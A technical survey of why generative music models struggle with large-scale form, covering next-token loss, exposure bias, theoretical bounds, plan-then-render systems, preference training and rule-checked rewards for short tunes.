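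Models do not always learn local structure before long-range structure. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), small Transformers improved on the parts of a grammar in parallel, though there is no full theory of when this happens. The same models failed on deeply nested sequences. It is unclear whether they lacked the capacity or whether training failed to find a solution they could represent, but the paper conjectures that a two-layer Transformer could handle the nesting.

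Architecture also affects how quickly models improve with more data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), convolutional networks whose layers matched the branching of the languages' tree structure improved faster than Transformers did. Music has no fixed branching pattern for layers to match, because its sections vary in length.

These languages are tiny and perfectly regular, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for music. If music models learned in the same order, more training should eventually teach them form as well as texture. Further training did not improve the Jazz Transformer's long-range repetition, but the model had so few solos to learn from that it may just have been memorising them.

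## Does training to predict the next token neglect form?

A large collection contains many complete forms, but how much a model learns from them also depends on its training objective. The cross-entropy loss gives every token the same weight, and few tokens in a song depend on its overall plan. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suggest in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that equal weighting partly explains why language models struggle with long documents. Atassi goes further for music, arguing that pieces with the same form differ so much at large time scales that a model trained with this loss will fit the more regular patterns and never learn even simple forms.

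### A budget of bits for one song

A rough calculation shows how little the loss depends on the plan of a song. The 96-bar song in the earlier example, at 120 beats a minute, lasts 192 seconds and has 12 eight-bar sections. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) measured the loss of several models on multi-instrument MIDI files, and the best had a loss of 69.7 bits per second of music. At that rate, the song takes about 13,400 bits. The other figures in the table rest on illustrative assumptions.

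| Part of the song | Assumption | Bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the notes | 69.7 bits a second for 192 seconds | 13,400 | 100% |
| Which section comes next | 11 choices among four equally likely options | 22 | 0.16% |
| When each section ends | 12 choices between early, on time and late | 19 | 0.14% |
| Saving from copying one returning chorus | 90% of the bits in a 16-second section | 1,000 | 7.5% |

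Specifying the order and length of the sections takes 41 bits, the same number as 0.6 seconds of ordinary notes. Copying a single chorus saves about 1,000 bits. The measured rate does not include that saving, because the model could not copy a chorus from a minute earlier. Its context held only 1,024 tokens, or about 15 seconds.

A model can also achieve nearly all of this reduction in loss without learning when the chorus is due. During training it is given real songs, so it only has to recognise the first notes of a returning chorus and copy the rest. When the model generates a song, it has to start the chorus itself, and minimising the loss did little to teach it when.

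Suppose real songs have 11 section boundaries and follow the usual plan at 90% of them, but a model gives the usual next section a probability of only 50%. This adds 0.53 bits to the loss at each boundary, or about 6 bits per song, which is 0.04% of the song's total loss. Yet 31% of real songs would follow the usual plan at every boundary, compared with about 1 in 2,000 generated ones. A fault that barely changes the loss can therefore affect most of the output, as with parallel fifths in chorales.

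The 41 bits cover only the order and length of sections. Preparing a cadence over twenty bars, or varying a theme, slightly changes the odds of many notes. Such development may therefore account for far more bits than the section plan, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Does the loss register form in real music?

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) measured a similar budget for text, using 10,000 documents of about 32,800 tokens each. Only 1.42% of the tokens were easy to predict from the full document but much harder from the previous 4,096 tokens alone. A model limited to those 4,096 tokens would therefore have only slightly higher average loss.

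Bjare, Cantisani and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio*) trained a Transformer on recordings of 17,730 popular songs, with a window of about seven minutes. They measured the model's average surprise in each section of songs from three collections. When a section returned, surprise fell in the largest collection, which was also the most similar to the training songs. The change was not significant in the other two, which had about 70 songs each. When a new type of section entered, surprise rose in all three.

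So the loss is usually higher when the music contrasts with what came before and lower when it repeats, even if the repeat is a new performance and not an exact copy. Some of the increase for contrast may come from loudness rather than form, because surprise also rose with loudness (correlations between 0.45 and 0.70), and a chorus is often louder than the verse before it.

*Museformer* (2022) reports how a change to a model affected both its loss and a measure of form. The model, also called Museformer, is a Transformer for multi-instrument MIDI songs of about 95 bars. When it writes a bar, it reads in full the bars 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 back, the distances at which songs most often repeat, and reads only summaries of the rest. In a variant that instead read the eight most recent bars in full, the loss on long passages was about 10% higher, at 0.48 bits per token compared with 0.43.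 The similarity error, which measures how far the pattern of repetition across distances of up to 40 bars departs from that of real songs, rose from 0.95% to 6.39%.

The missing bars did affect the loss, but much less than they affected the similarity error. Across different models, though, the loss better matched listeners' judgments. Ten people scored Museformer and four rival systems for long-term structure, and their scores ranked the five in the same order as the loss on long passages, from Museformer at 6.72 out of 10 to a Music Transformer at 5.30. The similarity error ranked them differently. Transformer-XL, which processes a song in chunks and keeps a memory of earlier ones, had the worst similarity error but the second-highest listener score. The scores varied widely and some gaps were tiny, so the perfect match is partly luck, but it is still evidence against the idea that the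 loss is insensitive to form.

*Cross entropy as objective function for music generative models* (2020) defends the loss more directly. In its experiments, generated melodies became more consistent as the loss fell. Randomness disappeared early in training, but consistency across a whole melody took many more iterations. This fits the idea that the loss rewards long-range structure weakly and late in training.

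### What noise and shuffling do to the loss

If the loss strongly rewarded good form, damaging the form of a real piece should raise the loss. Li, Liu and Wang (2026) tested this on MusicGen and YuE in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*. They took 15-second clips (750 steps at MusicGen's 50 steps a second) and, starting at the five-second mark, replaced between 0.1 and 4 seconds of music with white noise of the same loudness.

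The tests used three kinds of music: 20 songs from MusicGen's training data, 140 clips that MusicGen generated, and 78 classical pieces unlike its training data. For all three kinds and all four versions of MusicGen, short bursts of noise left the total loss about the same, and longer bursts lowered it. The correlation between the length of the noise and the change in loss was stronger than −0.85. YuE behaved the same way on the training songs and the classical pieces. On music that YuE generated, the length of the noise made no significant difference, but every noisy clip had a lower loss than the clean version.

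Li and colleagues then followed the loss step by step. It spiked for about the first 100 milliseconds of noise, or five steps, because the noise did not fit the music before it. It then dropped and stayed low until the noise ended, regardless of the earlier music. When the music resumed, the loss fluctuated around its usual level. They call this pattern the "Context Amnesia Effect".

White noise is monotonous, so even a perfect predictor would have a lower loss on a few seconds of it than on a few seconds of a band. The drop in loss therefore isn't a sign of a defect, but it does show that a low loss doesn't guarantee good music. The unsteady recovery after the noise is better evidence that the models lose track of earlier context, since the music before the noise was still inside the window.

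Shuffling is closer to a test of form because it changes only the order of the musical material. Li and colleagues shuffled segments of 1 to 200 steps. Shuffling short segments raised the loss sharply, but shuffling long ones left the overall loss almost unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss can't detect damage to long-range structure.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. Its longest segment, 200 steps, lasts four seconds, or two bars at 120 beats a minute. A 15-second clip is too short for a verse, a chorus and a return. The experiment shows that rearranging bars barely changes the overall loss, but it did not rearrange sections.

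The average loss per step can also barely change even when a model assigns a much higher probability to the original order. A segment moved as a block is still ordinary music inside, so the loss should rise mainly at the joins. If the joins added 20 bits in total, the original order would be about a million times likelier under the model than the altered one, but over 750 steps the average would rise by less than 0.03 bits per step. To find out whether a model can tell good order from bad, researchers would have to compare the total probabilities it assigns to the same clip in both orders.

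*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that shuffling text more than 2,000 tokens before the word being predicted barely affected a long-context language model's predictions. When the model could copy the word from that distant text, replacing the text with random text hurt predictions more than shuffling it did. The model used distant context mainly to look up words that had already occurred, and hardly used their order. A music model that used context this way could identify which tunes a piece contains but not its current position in the form.

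### How small errors build up

Exposure bias is a separate problem. It arises because the model trains on real music but generates by continuing its own output. After it produces an unusual chord or a slight change of tempo, it has to continue a passage unlike anything in its training data, so its predictions are less reliable and another slip is more likely.

Whether a model's mistakes ruin a long piece depends on whether it recovers from them. Suppose it has a 1% chance in each bar of drifting away from the song's key and never returns. After 8 bars, 92% of its pieces are still in the key, but after 96 bars only 38% are. If instead it has a 50% chance of returning in each bar after a slip, about 98% of pieces are in the key at any point, however long the pieces are. Mistakes in form may be harder to recover from than wrong notes, because a song that skips its second chorus contains no wrong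 note for the model to react to.

Researchers have disagreed about how serious exposure bias is for text. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that models lose some quality when they continue from their own output, but that the loss is limited and does not grow as the text gets longer. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concluded that errors do accumulate, and that perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, doesn't capture this.

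Audio models may be more vulnerable to errors in their own output. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that the quality of a model that cleans up speech dropped considerably when it had to predict from its own earlier output. The paper attributes part of the drop to predicting several codes at once, which makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. MusicGen predicts four codes at each step. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 4% of steps would contain an error.

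Several studies report that generated music gets worse as it gets longer. In *Anchored Cyclic Generation*, Cao, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models on 140,000 piano scores and measured how varied the pitches and note lengths were in the generated music. In 30-second pieces, a Music Transformer's pitch variety was 1.95 bits, close to the 1.92 of real music. In two-minute pieces it was 3.49 bits, compared with 2.20 for real music. This is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely pitches instead of 4 or 5. The variety of its note lengths rose to 3.19 bits, three times the real value of 1.06.

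Cao and colleagues blame accumulated errors. To reduce them, their system writes a short block of notes, converts it back into a compact summary, and uses these summaries to predict the next block. Its two-minute pieces had a pitch variety of 2.43 bits, much closer to that of real music. However, their proof that the method reduces errors assumes that its predictions are at least as accurate as those of an ordinary model, which is the point at issue. The paper also reports the same four values for one rival system at 30 seconds and at two minutes, which looks like a copying error and makes the comparison slightly less trustworthy.

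The Museformer experiment suggests another cause of the Music Transformer's decline. When a Music Transformer trained on short chunks of songs predicted real songs, its perplexity rose from 1.66 over 1,024 tokens to 2.55 over 10,240. Its input was real music, so its own mistakes can't explain the increase. The songs were longer than its training examples, and the same mismatch could have spoiled the two-minute piano pieces.

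*MusicWeaver* (2025) reports that between 60 and 180 seconds, the structure score fell by at least 10 points for every rival system and by 3.3 points for its own system, which works from an explicit plan. *LiveBand* (2026) tested systems that generate live accompaniment over 20 seconds. One rival's results got worse, while LiveBand's stayed level or improved. Drift clearly occurs in generated music, but some systems avoid it for short stretches, and none of these experiments isolates exposure bias as the cause.

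### When next-token prediction is enough

In principle, the next-token objective accounts for large-scale form. The probability of a whole song is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The training loss summed over a song's tokens is therefore $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to the whole song. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would give every possible song its true probability, so its choruses would return as often, and at the same points, as they do in real songs. For this reason, Helm and colleagues note, weighting all tokens equally is the right choice with unlimited data.

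Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that imperfect models can also come close to matching real documents. They consider a test that receives the start of a real document and *k* more tokens, which are either the real continuation or written by a model. The test answers yes or no, and its advantage is the difference between how often it answers yes to the model's continuations and to the real ones. An advantage of 0 means the test can't tell them apart. For music, such a test might check whether the chorus returns after the bridge.

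The proof shows that if a test has an advantage of α, making the continuations it flags less likely lowers the loss by at least α²/4*k* per token. A slightly larger network can make this adjustment, so if enlarging the network and training it again hardly lowers the loss, no such test can exist. The loss can't keep falling, so most network sizes in a large enough range pass this check. Cao and Vempala show that a size picked at random from that range works with a probability of at least 90%. Nobody has to know what the tests are, so training would not need a definition of good form.

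The theorem covers recurrent networks, not Transformers, and only tests of limited size and running time. "Optimising" means finding the network with the lowest loss of any within the limits on network size and running time, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The loss is averaged over the true distribution, not a finite collection of examples, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many examples a model would need. The running time that the proof allows for grows exponentially with *k*, which they believe is unavoidable for some kinds of document.

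Their example is a text that gives a large number followed by its prime factors. Someone who chooses the primes first can write the text easily, but a model that writes the number first must then factor it. A fugue whose themes must eventually combine poses a similar difficulty, since a composer can work out the combination before writing the opening. This is only an analogy, as nobody has shown that fugues are hard in this technical sense, and the order of sections in a pop song surely isn't.

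For form, the length *k* matters most, because a test that covers only the next second of music can't detect whether a section returns. Cao and Vempala also show that if a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value by δ nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), a test's advantage is at most $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$. The table applies this bound to a model that takes 50 steps a second, as MusicGen does, with an illustrative excess loss of 0.001 nats per step.

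| Length that the test can examine | Steps | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2 seconds (one bar) | 100 | 0.22 |
| 16 seconds (eight bars) | 800 | 0.63 |
| 3 minutes (a whole song) | 9,000 | 1 (no limit) |

An excess loss small enough to make a tenth of a second nearly indistinguishable from real music guarantees nothing about a whole song. The model might still have good form, but its loss would not prove it. Training may also push the model less strongly to improve over long spans. If a test has an advantage of 0.2, the proof guarantees a reduction in the loss of 0.002 nats per step when the test covers five steps, but only 0.0000125 when it covers 800. These are minimum reductions, and correcting some faults of form, such as failing to repeat a chorus, would reduce the loss far more.

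By the theorem, next-token prediction is enough to learn form if training can bring the excess loss close enough to zero. The bit budget is consistent with this, because a model with limited size and data can reduce its loss much more by improving local detail and copying than by learning when sections should change. Atassi's claim that form is unlearnable is therefore too strong. Models with longer windows have learned to copy a chorus, which follows the same rule in every song.

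*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token training with enough data avoids the growing errors associated with exposure bias if the family of models includes the true distribution. Otherwise, the trained model's error can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, even when a much better model exists in the same family. In the worst case, ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.0001 for the best model could become 0.05 over the steps MusicGen takes to generate 10 seconds of music, and 0.9 over three minutes. Any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness.

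Because MusicGen has a 30-second window, no setting of its weights can match the true distribution of real music. A model whose window holds the whole song may still be too small to represent that distribution, but this is harder to show.

The choice of objective can matter in practice even when next-token prediction would suffice in theory. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to predict several future tokens at once beat next-token models at finding paths through networks, arithmetic puzzles and logic problems. It also proves that, on a simplified path-finding task, such training leads a small Transformer to look at the destination first and then work backwards. It is unknown whether it would lead a music model to prepare a return in advance.

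### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

A generated song could have poor form because the model never learned when sections should return, or because it learned this but failed to apply it when continuing its own output. An experimenter could separate the two by having the model complete a real song from its first two minutes, then write the last minute of a song it had generated from the start. If the endings had good form after real music and poor form after generated music, exposure bias would be the main cause. If both endings had poor form, the model would not have learned the form.

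The second result would not show whether the objective or the data caused the problem. To test that, researchers could train identical networks on the same whole songs, with a context window longer than any song, and change only the loss. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) uses this design on text. It trains some Transformers only to predict the next token and others partly to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, then has both kinds generate one token at a time.

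Helm and colleagues propose another loss, which predicts each token twice, with a long context and a short one, and gives more weight to tokens whose predictions differ. They used this loss to extend Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context. The best weighting raised the model's average score on long-context tests to 68.5, compared with 67.1 for equal weights, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 63.4 to 60.2. A gentler weighting reached 67.7 on the long-context tests without lowering its general knowledge score.

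In music, this weighting might mainly strengthen copying, because the notes of repeated sections benefit most from a long context. The experiment would therefore also need a loss that gives extra weight to the first few notes of each section, and it would have to score the timing of returns and contrasts separately from the amount of repetition. If form improved with the new weights on the same data, the original objective had given it too little weight. A shortage of examples would be the better explanation if all the versions improved only with more songs.

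## Does it help to plan the form first, or to reward it?

Planning the form and rewarding it both help, at least with ordering sections and bringing them back. With planning, a model writes an outline of the piece before it writes any notes. With reward, a program or a learned judge scores finished pieces, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can try either method without first settling whether the loss, the data or exposure bias causes weak form.

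Planning the form first and rewarding it both also give form more weight in training. In the 96-bar example song, the order and length of the sections accounted for 41 of about 13,400 bits. For a separate model that predicts only the outline, those 41 bits are the entire loss. A reward applies to the whole piece, so it can drop sharply when a chorus fails to return, even if only a few tokens caused the failure.

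### Composing a score from the outline down

Wang, Min and Xia published a system in 2024 that composes a song in four stages, using diffusion models that build on one another's output, a design called cascaded diffusion. The first stage produces the form, and the other three fill it in with increasing detail. For each segment, the system uses only selected parts of the music it has already written. Because the first stage fixes the form before any notes exist, a later mistake in the notes can't make the system skip a section.

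The system is slow, since it has to run a complete diffusion process for every segment. Chen, Tan and Yang (2025), in *Segment-Factorized Full-Song Generation on Symbolic Piano Music*, kept the idea of starting from the form but used a Transformer to write the notes, which made generation about ten times faster. Their model takes the form from the user, as a list of segments with a first bar, a last bar and a letter for each. It can write the segments in any order. For each one, it reads up to eight bars from each of four passages:

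- the nearest finished segment before it
- the nearest finished segment after it
- the seed, which is the segment written first and carries the main idea
- the first finished segment with the same letter.

It also reads a short summary of every finished bar. As a formula, with $G_i$ for the summary,

$$P(\text{song}\mid\text{form}) \approx \prod_{i} P(\text{segment}_i \mid \text{before}_i,\ \text{after}_i,\ \text{seed},\ \text{same letter}_i,\ G_i).$$

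Suppose a model writes the segments of a short ABAB piece in the order second, first, fourth, third. When it reaches the third segment, which is the second A, it reads the B on either side and the first A, so it can always copy the first A, however many bars separate the two. With a sliding window like MusicGen's, the first A may have fallen outside the window by then.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 32,090 piano versions of pop songs. A program found the segments in each song by comparing bars and grouping similar ones. To test the model, they gave it the forms of 45 songs it had not seen and had it write new music to them. The cascaded system received the same forms, so the test did not cover its form-writing stage. A third model, trained on eight-bar fragments, received no form. The table shows the structureness indicator, which measures how strongly material repeats.

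| Length of repeated segment | No form | Cascaded diffusion | Segment model | Real songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 bars | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 8–16 bars | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 16 bars or more | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Supplying the form almost tripled long-range repetition, but it was still only about a third of the value for real songs. The segment model reached 75%, 59% and 34% of the real values at the three scales, close to the Jazz Transformer's 75%, 50% and 34%. This is disappointing because the model was given which segments shared a letter and had access to the earlier one. The shortfall may be partly because the model generates at most eight bars at a time, so a repeat of 16 bars or more requires at least two good copies in a row.

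Listeners did not rate the music higher for its extra repetition. Chen and colleagues had 44 people rate the music from 1 to 5. For overall quality, the model without a form scored 3.36, the segment model 3.14 and the cascaded system 3.02, while real songs scored 4.00. The segment model scored much higher than the model without a form for keeping to the opening idea (3.59 against 2.34), but only the segment model had received that idea. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model without a form scored higher on overall quality because it always writes forwards and so sounds more fluent. They also found that their own model's segments shared a theme but seemed loosely connected, without the build-up that leads from a verse to a chorus.

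### Is the plan or its execution the weak point?

The plans in that test came from real songs, so the remaining gap must have arisen when the models turned them into notes. An experiment with melodies in *RPPNet* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its system uses two networks. The first writes a plan as a series of groups of one to three notes, specifying each group's position, length, rhythm pattern and whether the line rises or falls. The second then chooses the notes.

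Fifteen people rated 32-bar melodies from 1 to 10. Melodies built on the system's own plans scored 6.69 for overall impression, and human melodies scored 7.47. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the system's plans with ones extracted from human melodies, the score was 6.61, which is not significantly different from 6.69. This suggests that the note-writing network, or something the plans leave out, accounts for most of the gap between the system's melodies and human ones. The plans did matter, though, because the overall score fell to 6.09 when the researchers cut the training melodies into random groups of similar lengths.

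These plans describe rhythm and contour a few notes at a time, which is much finer detail than a list of sections. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that wrote its own verse-and-chorus outline would do as well as a model given a real outline.

### Planning for audio

The simplest way to plan audio is to have a language model write the outline as text. Atassi tried this in 2024 with 150-second pieces, dividing the work between ChatGPT and MusicGen as in the system described earlier. ChatGPT had to choose the form before writing a prompt for each part, and one of its plans was A–B–C–B′–A′–C′. Each part also had a number identifying the earlier part it should vary, or −1 for new material.

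MusicGen then generates the parts. When a part should return, the software gives MusicGen 15 seconds of the original as an audio prompt and fades out its influence over 10 seconds. Between parts, it blends the predictions for the old and new text prompts over five seconds, so that the music doesn't jump. Because the software supplies the original audio again, a part can return long after it has left MusicGen's 30-second window, and the return doesn't come from anything MusicGen learned about form.

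Non-musicians rated ten pieces from each source for overall quality. The planned pieces averaged 3.89 out of 5, MusicGen without a plan 3.50, and stock music 3.98. The planned pieces may have scored higher than unplanned MusicGen because of their returning parts, but they also had a new prompt every 20 to 30 seconds, which adds variety. A version with the same prompts but no returning parts would have separated the two effects.

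Newer song generators train a model to write the plan. In a planner-and-renderer design, this model writes a compact description of the whole song, and a second model turns it into sound. The planner is usually a language model, and the renderer is usually a diffusion model or a closely related model. Because the plan is far shorter than the audio codes, the planner can keep much more of the song in its context.

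Systems differ in what they put in the plan. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe two from 2026. Qwen-Music's planner, a language model with 3 billion parameters, first writes melody tokens that set out the contour of the vocal line. YuE2 writes a score that the user can edit, along with tokens for the song's broader content, and renders both as stereo sound. Unlike a list of section names, either kind of plan can show that the second chorus has the same tune as the first. Qwen-Music's developers report that it matched the strongest closed commercial systems in blind tests with experts. But Modrzejewski and colleagues found no comparison of what the different kinds of plan contribute, and the systems also differ in their data, so it's unclear how much of the quality comes from planning.

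### Clean plans in training, imperfect plans in use

The design has a weakness that resembles exposure bias. Developers train the renderer by extracting a plan from a real recording and teaching the renderer to reproduce the recording from that plan, so the plan always fits the music. When the system composes a new song, the renderer instead receives the planner's prediction, which contains mistakes that would not appear in a plan extracted from a recording.

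Suppose the planner writes the melody of the second chorus and gets two notes wrong. The renderer was trained on plans that matched the music, so it will probably sing the wrong notes. If the mistake is one that no real plan contains, such as a beat missing from one bar, the renderer has not been trained to handle it, and the sound quality may suffer. Modrzejewski and colleagues call this mismatch between training plans and generated plans the central difficulty of the design. One remedy they describe is to train the renderer on imperfect plans and let it use the context of the whole song. A renderer trained this way could in principle detect that the first chorus had different notes.

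RPPNet seems to have avoided this problem, since its own plans did as well as human ones. But its plans hold only a few simple attributes per group of notes, while a song planner may have to predict thousands of tokens without a serious mistake.

### SongSculpt: a plan and a preference stage

A song generator published in November 2026 makes it possible to compare the effect of a plan with that of a reward. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SongSculpt*, use a plan with two parts. The first part has six fields for the whole song: genre, sound, mood, energy, theme and vocals. The second has nine fields for each section:

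| What the fields describe | Fields for each section |
|---|---|
| Place in the song | Structural function, such as verse or chorus |
| Build-up | Energy, change in energy, energy relative to the rest of the song |
| Sound | Sound style, instruments, density of the arrangement, whether there are vocals |
| Character | Mood |

The planner is a language model with 4 billion parameters. It learned the task first from descriptions of each section in order, and then from a single description of the whole song, which is closer to what a user would type. Each description also stated the number of sections. The audio model reads the six global fields, followed by each section's fields, lyrics and audio in turn, much as YuE places each section's lyrics next to its sound. An extra component summarises the last moments of one section to help the next one begin smoothly.

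Three of the nine fields deal with energy, so the plan can specify a build towards the chorus. It contains no melody, key or chords. If it lists two choruses, it doesn't specify whether they have the same tune, and the audio model has to infer that from the labels, the lyrics and the music so far.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on about 1.3 million songs. Other models found the section boundaries, described the music and filled in the plan fields, so the training plans contained errors.

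They then added preference training, which uses pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely. For each song, they generated eight versions and scored them with several automatic measures, including SongBench, a learned measure of song quality. From these scores they built about 140,000 pairs that compared whole songs, single sections or the joins between sections. To compare sections fairly, they kept the preceding music identical and regenerated only from the start of the section.

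The loss for a pair depends on a region *R*, which is a section, a join or the whole song. Let $\Delta$ be the change since the start of preference training in the average log-probability per token over that region. With $w$ for the preferred version and $l$ for the other, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - \Delta_l]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred version over the other. Because it uses an average over the region, a join of a few seconds can count as much as a three-minute song. Ordinary next-token training, which weights every token equally, gives a join almost no influence.

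| System | SongBench score for structure | Listeners' rating for clear structure (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SongSculpt without plan or preference training | 5.83 | not tested |
| SongSculpt without preference training | 6.04 | not tested |
| SongSculpt | 6.66 | 4.01 |
| LeVo 2, the best open rival | 6.58 | 3.83 |
| Suno v5.5 | 7.03 | 4.22 |

The plan raised the structure score by 0.21, and preference training raised it by a further 0.62. The second gain is hard to interpret because SongBench was used both to help choose the winning versions and to score the result. Training a system towards a benchmark's preferences should raise its score on that benchmark whether or not the form improves. The gain from the plan does not have this problem, since neither version in that comparison had preference training, but it is small and comes from one training run per version.

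Listeners' ratings provide some independent support, as Wang and colleagues found the same order in them, with Suno v5.5 first, SongSculpt second and LeVo 2 third. But listeners didn't hear the versions without a plan or without preference training, so their ratings can't show which of the two helped. Suno has since released version 6.

### Rewarding a form that a program can check

A program can check exact repetition with certainty, so no learned judge is needed. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* takes this approach with single-line tunes in ABC notation. It introduces MusicConstraintBench, a set of 2,180 requests, each for one or more of eight properties such as key, metre or form, and MusicRLVR, a training method that uses the same checks as rewards.

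For the form requests, the tune must have exactly 16 bars. The program cuts it into four units of four bars and lists the pitch and length of every note in each bar, including rests. Two units match only if their lists are identical.

| Form | Units that must match | Units that must differ |
|---|---|---|
| AABA | 1 and 2; 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| AABB | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| ABAB | 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

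Six untrained language models each passed between 0% and 27% of the 120 requests that focus on form. About half of these requests also ask for one other property, and a tune must meet every requirement to pass. Some failures had little to do with form. The instructions ban repeat signs, the normal way to write a repeat in ABC notation, and the checker accepted the notation in only 8% of MiniMax-M3's tunes and 16% of ChatMusician's. The two best models, Qwen3-32B (27%) and Llama-3.1-70B (17%), wrote acceptable notation nearly every time, so they failed mostly on form or the other property. The test did not include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

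MusicRLVR started from Qwen3-4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters that passed 10%. For each request, the model writes eight tunes. The program scores them, and training then makes the tunes with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This teaches the model nothing if all eight get the same score, which happens often if the only possible scores are pass and fail. The method therefore gives partial credit. For a request with *k* properties, a readable tune earns

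$$R = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f} s_f + 0.3\,A,$$

where *A* is 1 if the tune meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. For most properties, $s_f$ is simply 1 or 0. For form, it is

$$s_{\text{form}} = 0.7\,e + 0.3\,c,$$

where *e* is the share of bars that match where they should and *c* is 1 if the units that should differ do so. The next table applies these formulas to a request for ABAB and nothing else.

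| What the model writes | *e* | *c* | Reward | Reward with pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB, correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| ABAB with two wrong bars in the last unit | 0.75 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| The same unit four times | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Four different units | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 |

With pass-or-fail scores, 55% of the groups of eight taught the model nothing during the first 50 updates. Partial credit cut this to 31%.

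After 300 updates, which used 14,400 tunes and took less than four hours, the model passed 97% of the form requests. Its training included no correct tunes, only scores for its own attempts. The same model reached 91% with pass-or-fail rewards and 60% when fine-tuned on 12,890 examples built from Irish folk tunes. The 97% comes from a single run. Of seven more runs that each changed one setting, six scored between 84% and 97%, and one with a lower learning rate scored 55%.

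The result is narrower than it looks because all the form requests in the test also occur in training, though the model still had to write its own tunes. Across the whole benchmark, 733 requests include a form, often with several other properties or in combinations absent from training. On those, the trained model got the form right 66% of the time, up from 6%. When a request specified a length absent from training (4, 24 or 32 bars), the model met all the requirements only 18% of the time.

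### Why was ABAB the hardest?

The model fine-tuned on folk-tune examples generated the same unit four times for most ABAB requests. All three forms require one contrast and two matches, but only ABAB alternates its units, so the paper attributes the model's trouble with ABAB to that arrangement.

The failures suggest that the model has difficulty moving on from A. It remembered A without trouble, and its usual mistake was to keep repeating it. In AABA and AABB, the second unit copies the first, so a model that starts by copying is right in both. In ABAB, it has to write something new at bar 5, when the strongest pattern in its context is the four bars it has just finished. Once it has written A twice, a third copy becomes more likely. This explanation is an inference from the outputs, and the paper does not test it directly.

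When the researchers continued training this fine-tuned model with rewards, the share of ABAB tunes that repeated a single unit fell from 60% to 14%. But the result depended on how the reward was weighted. A tune that repeats one unit four times still earns almost half the full reward, which makes it a safe choice for a model that often gets the contrast wrong. With the weights shown above, 15 of the 120 form tunes consisted of one repeated unit. Changing the 0.7 in the first formula to 0.5 or 1 raised that number to 65 and 74, respectively. When the researchers started from the general language model and skipped the folk tunes, the choice of weights mattered much less.

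### What exact repetition leaves untested

The test covers only exact repetition, the first of the three meanings of structure. Composers who write AABA often change the end of the last A to bring the tune to a close, but such a tune would fail, as would one whose second A returned in a new key. A B section that differs from A by a single note, however, counts as a contrast. The tunes are also short (16 bars of four beats, or about 32 seconds at 120 beats a minute) and have only one melodic line.

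The training doesn't reward interesting music either, and the tunes stayed plain. Of the tunes the trained model wrote for the benchmark, 23% used three pitches or fewer, compared with 29% before training and none of 299 real Irish tunes. The paper warns that its scores measure compliance and should not be read as quality scores.

So rewards can teach a small model to follow a 16-bar plan that someone else chose, which makes it hard to argue that language models can't learn form at all. But developing material is a different skill. The music has to change in ways that make sense given what came before, and a program can't check that by comparing bars.

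### Measuring and rewriting a longer piece

A third approach lets a model revise its work, as a composer would. *Libretto* (Xu, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent (Claude Opus 4.8) writes complete pieces for several instruments, most around 100 bars long, or more than three minutes at 120 beats a minute. The agent writes in a text notation that states where in the bar each note starts, so it can find and change a passage without recalculating the timing of the rest.

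A program then measures the piece in 29 ways, covering rhythm, harmony, melody, texture, form and variation within the piece. It compares each value with those of 314 real songs and marks it as extreme if it falls in the bottom or top 5%. Real songs have 3.4 extreme values on average. A generated piece passes if it stays within the limit for extreme values, which is four to six depending on the genre, fits the genre well enough and doesn't copy existing music too closely. If it fails, the agent receives advice in musical terms, such as making the texture less sparse, and tries again, for up to three rounds. The system keeps the best version.

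On the first attempt, 10 of 16 pieces passed, and after revision 15 did. Xu did not compare revision with asking for a new piece, and the extra attempts alone could explain much of the gain. If each fresh attempt had the same 62% chance of passing as the first, two more attempts at each of the six failed pieces would produce about five passes, the same gain as revision. That calculation probably overestimates the success of fresh attempts, since the failed pieces may have been in harder genres, so a direct comparison is still needed.

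Few of the measurements concern form. There are four:

- how similar the two most similar bars in the piece are
- how different the two most different neighbouring bars are
- the number of different bars as a share of all the bars, so that a bar counts once however often it repeats
- the number of section boundaries per 100 bars.

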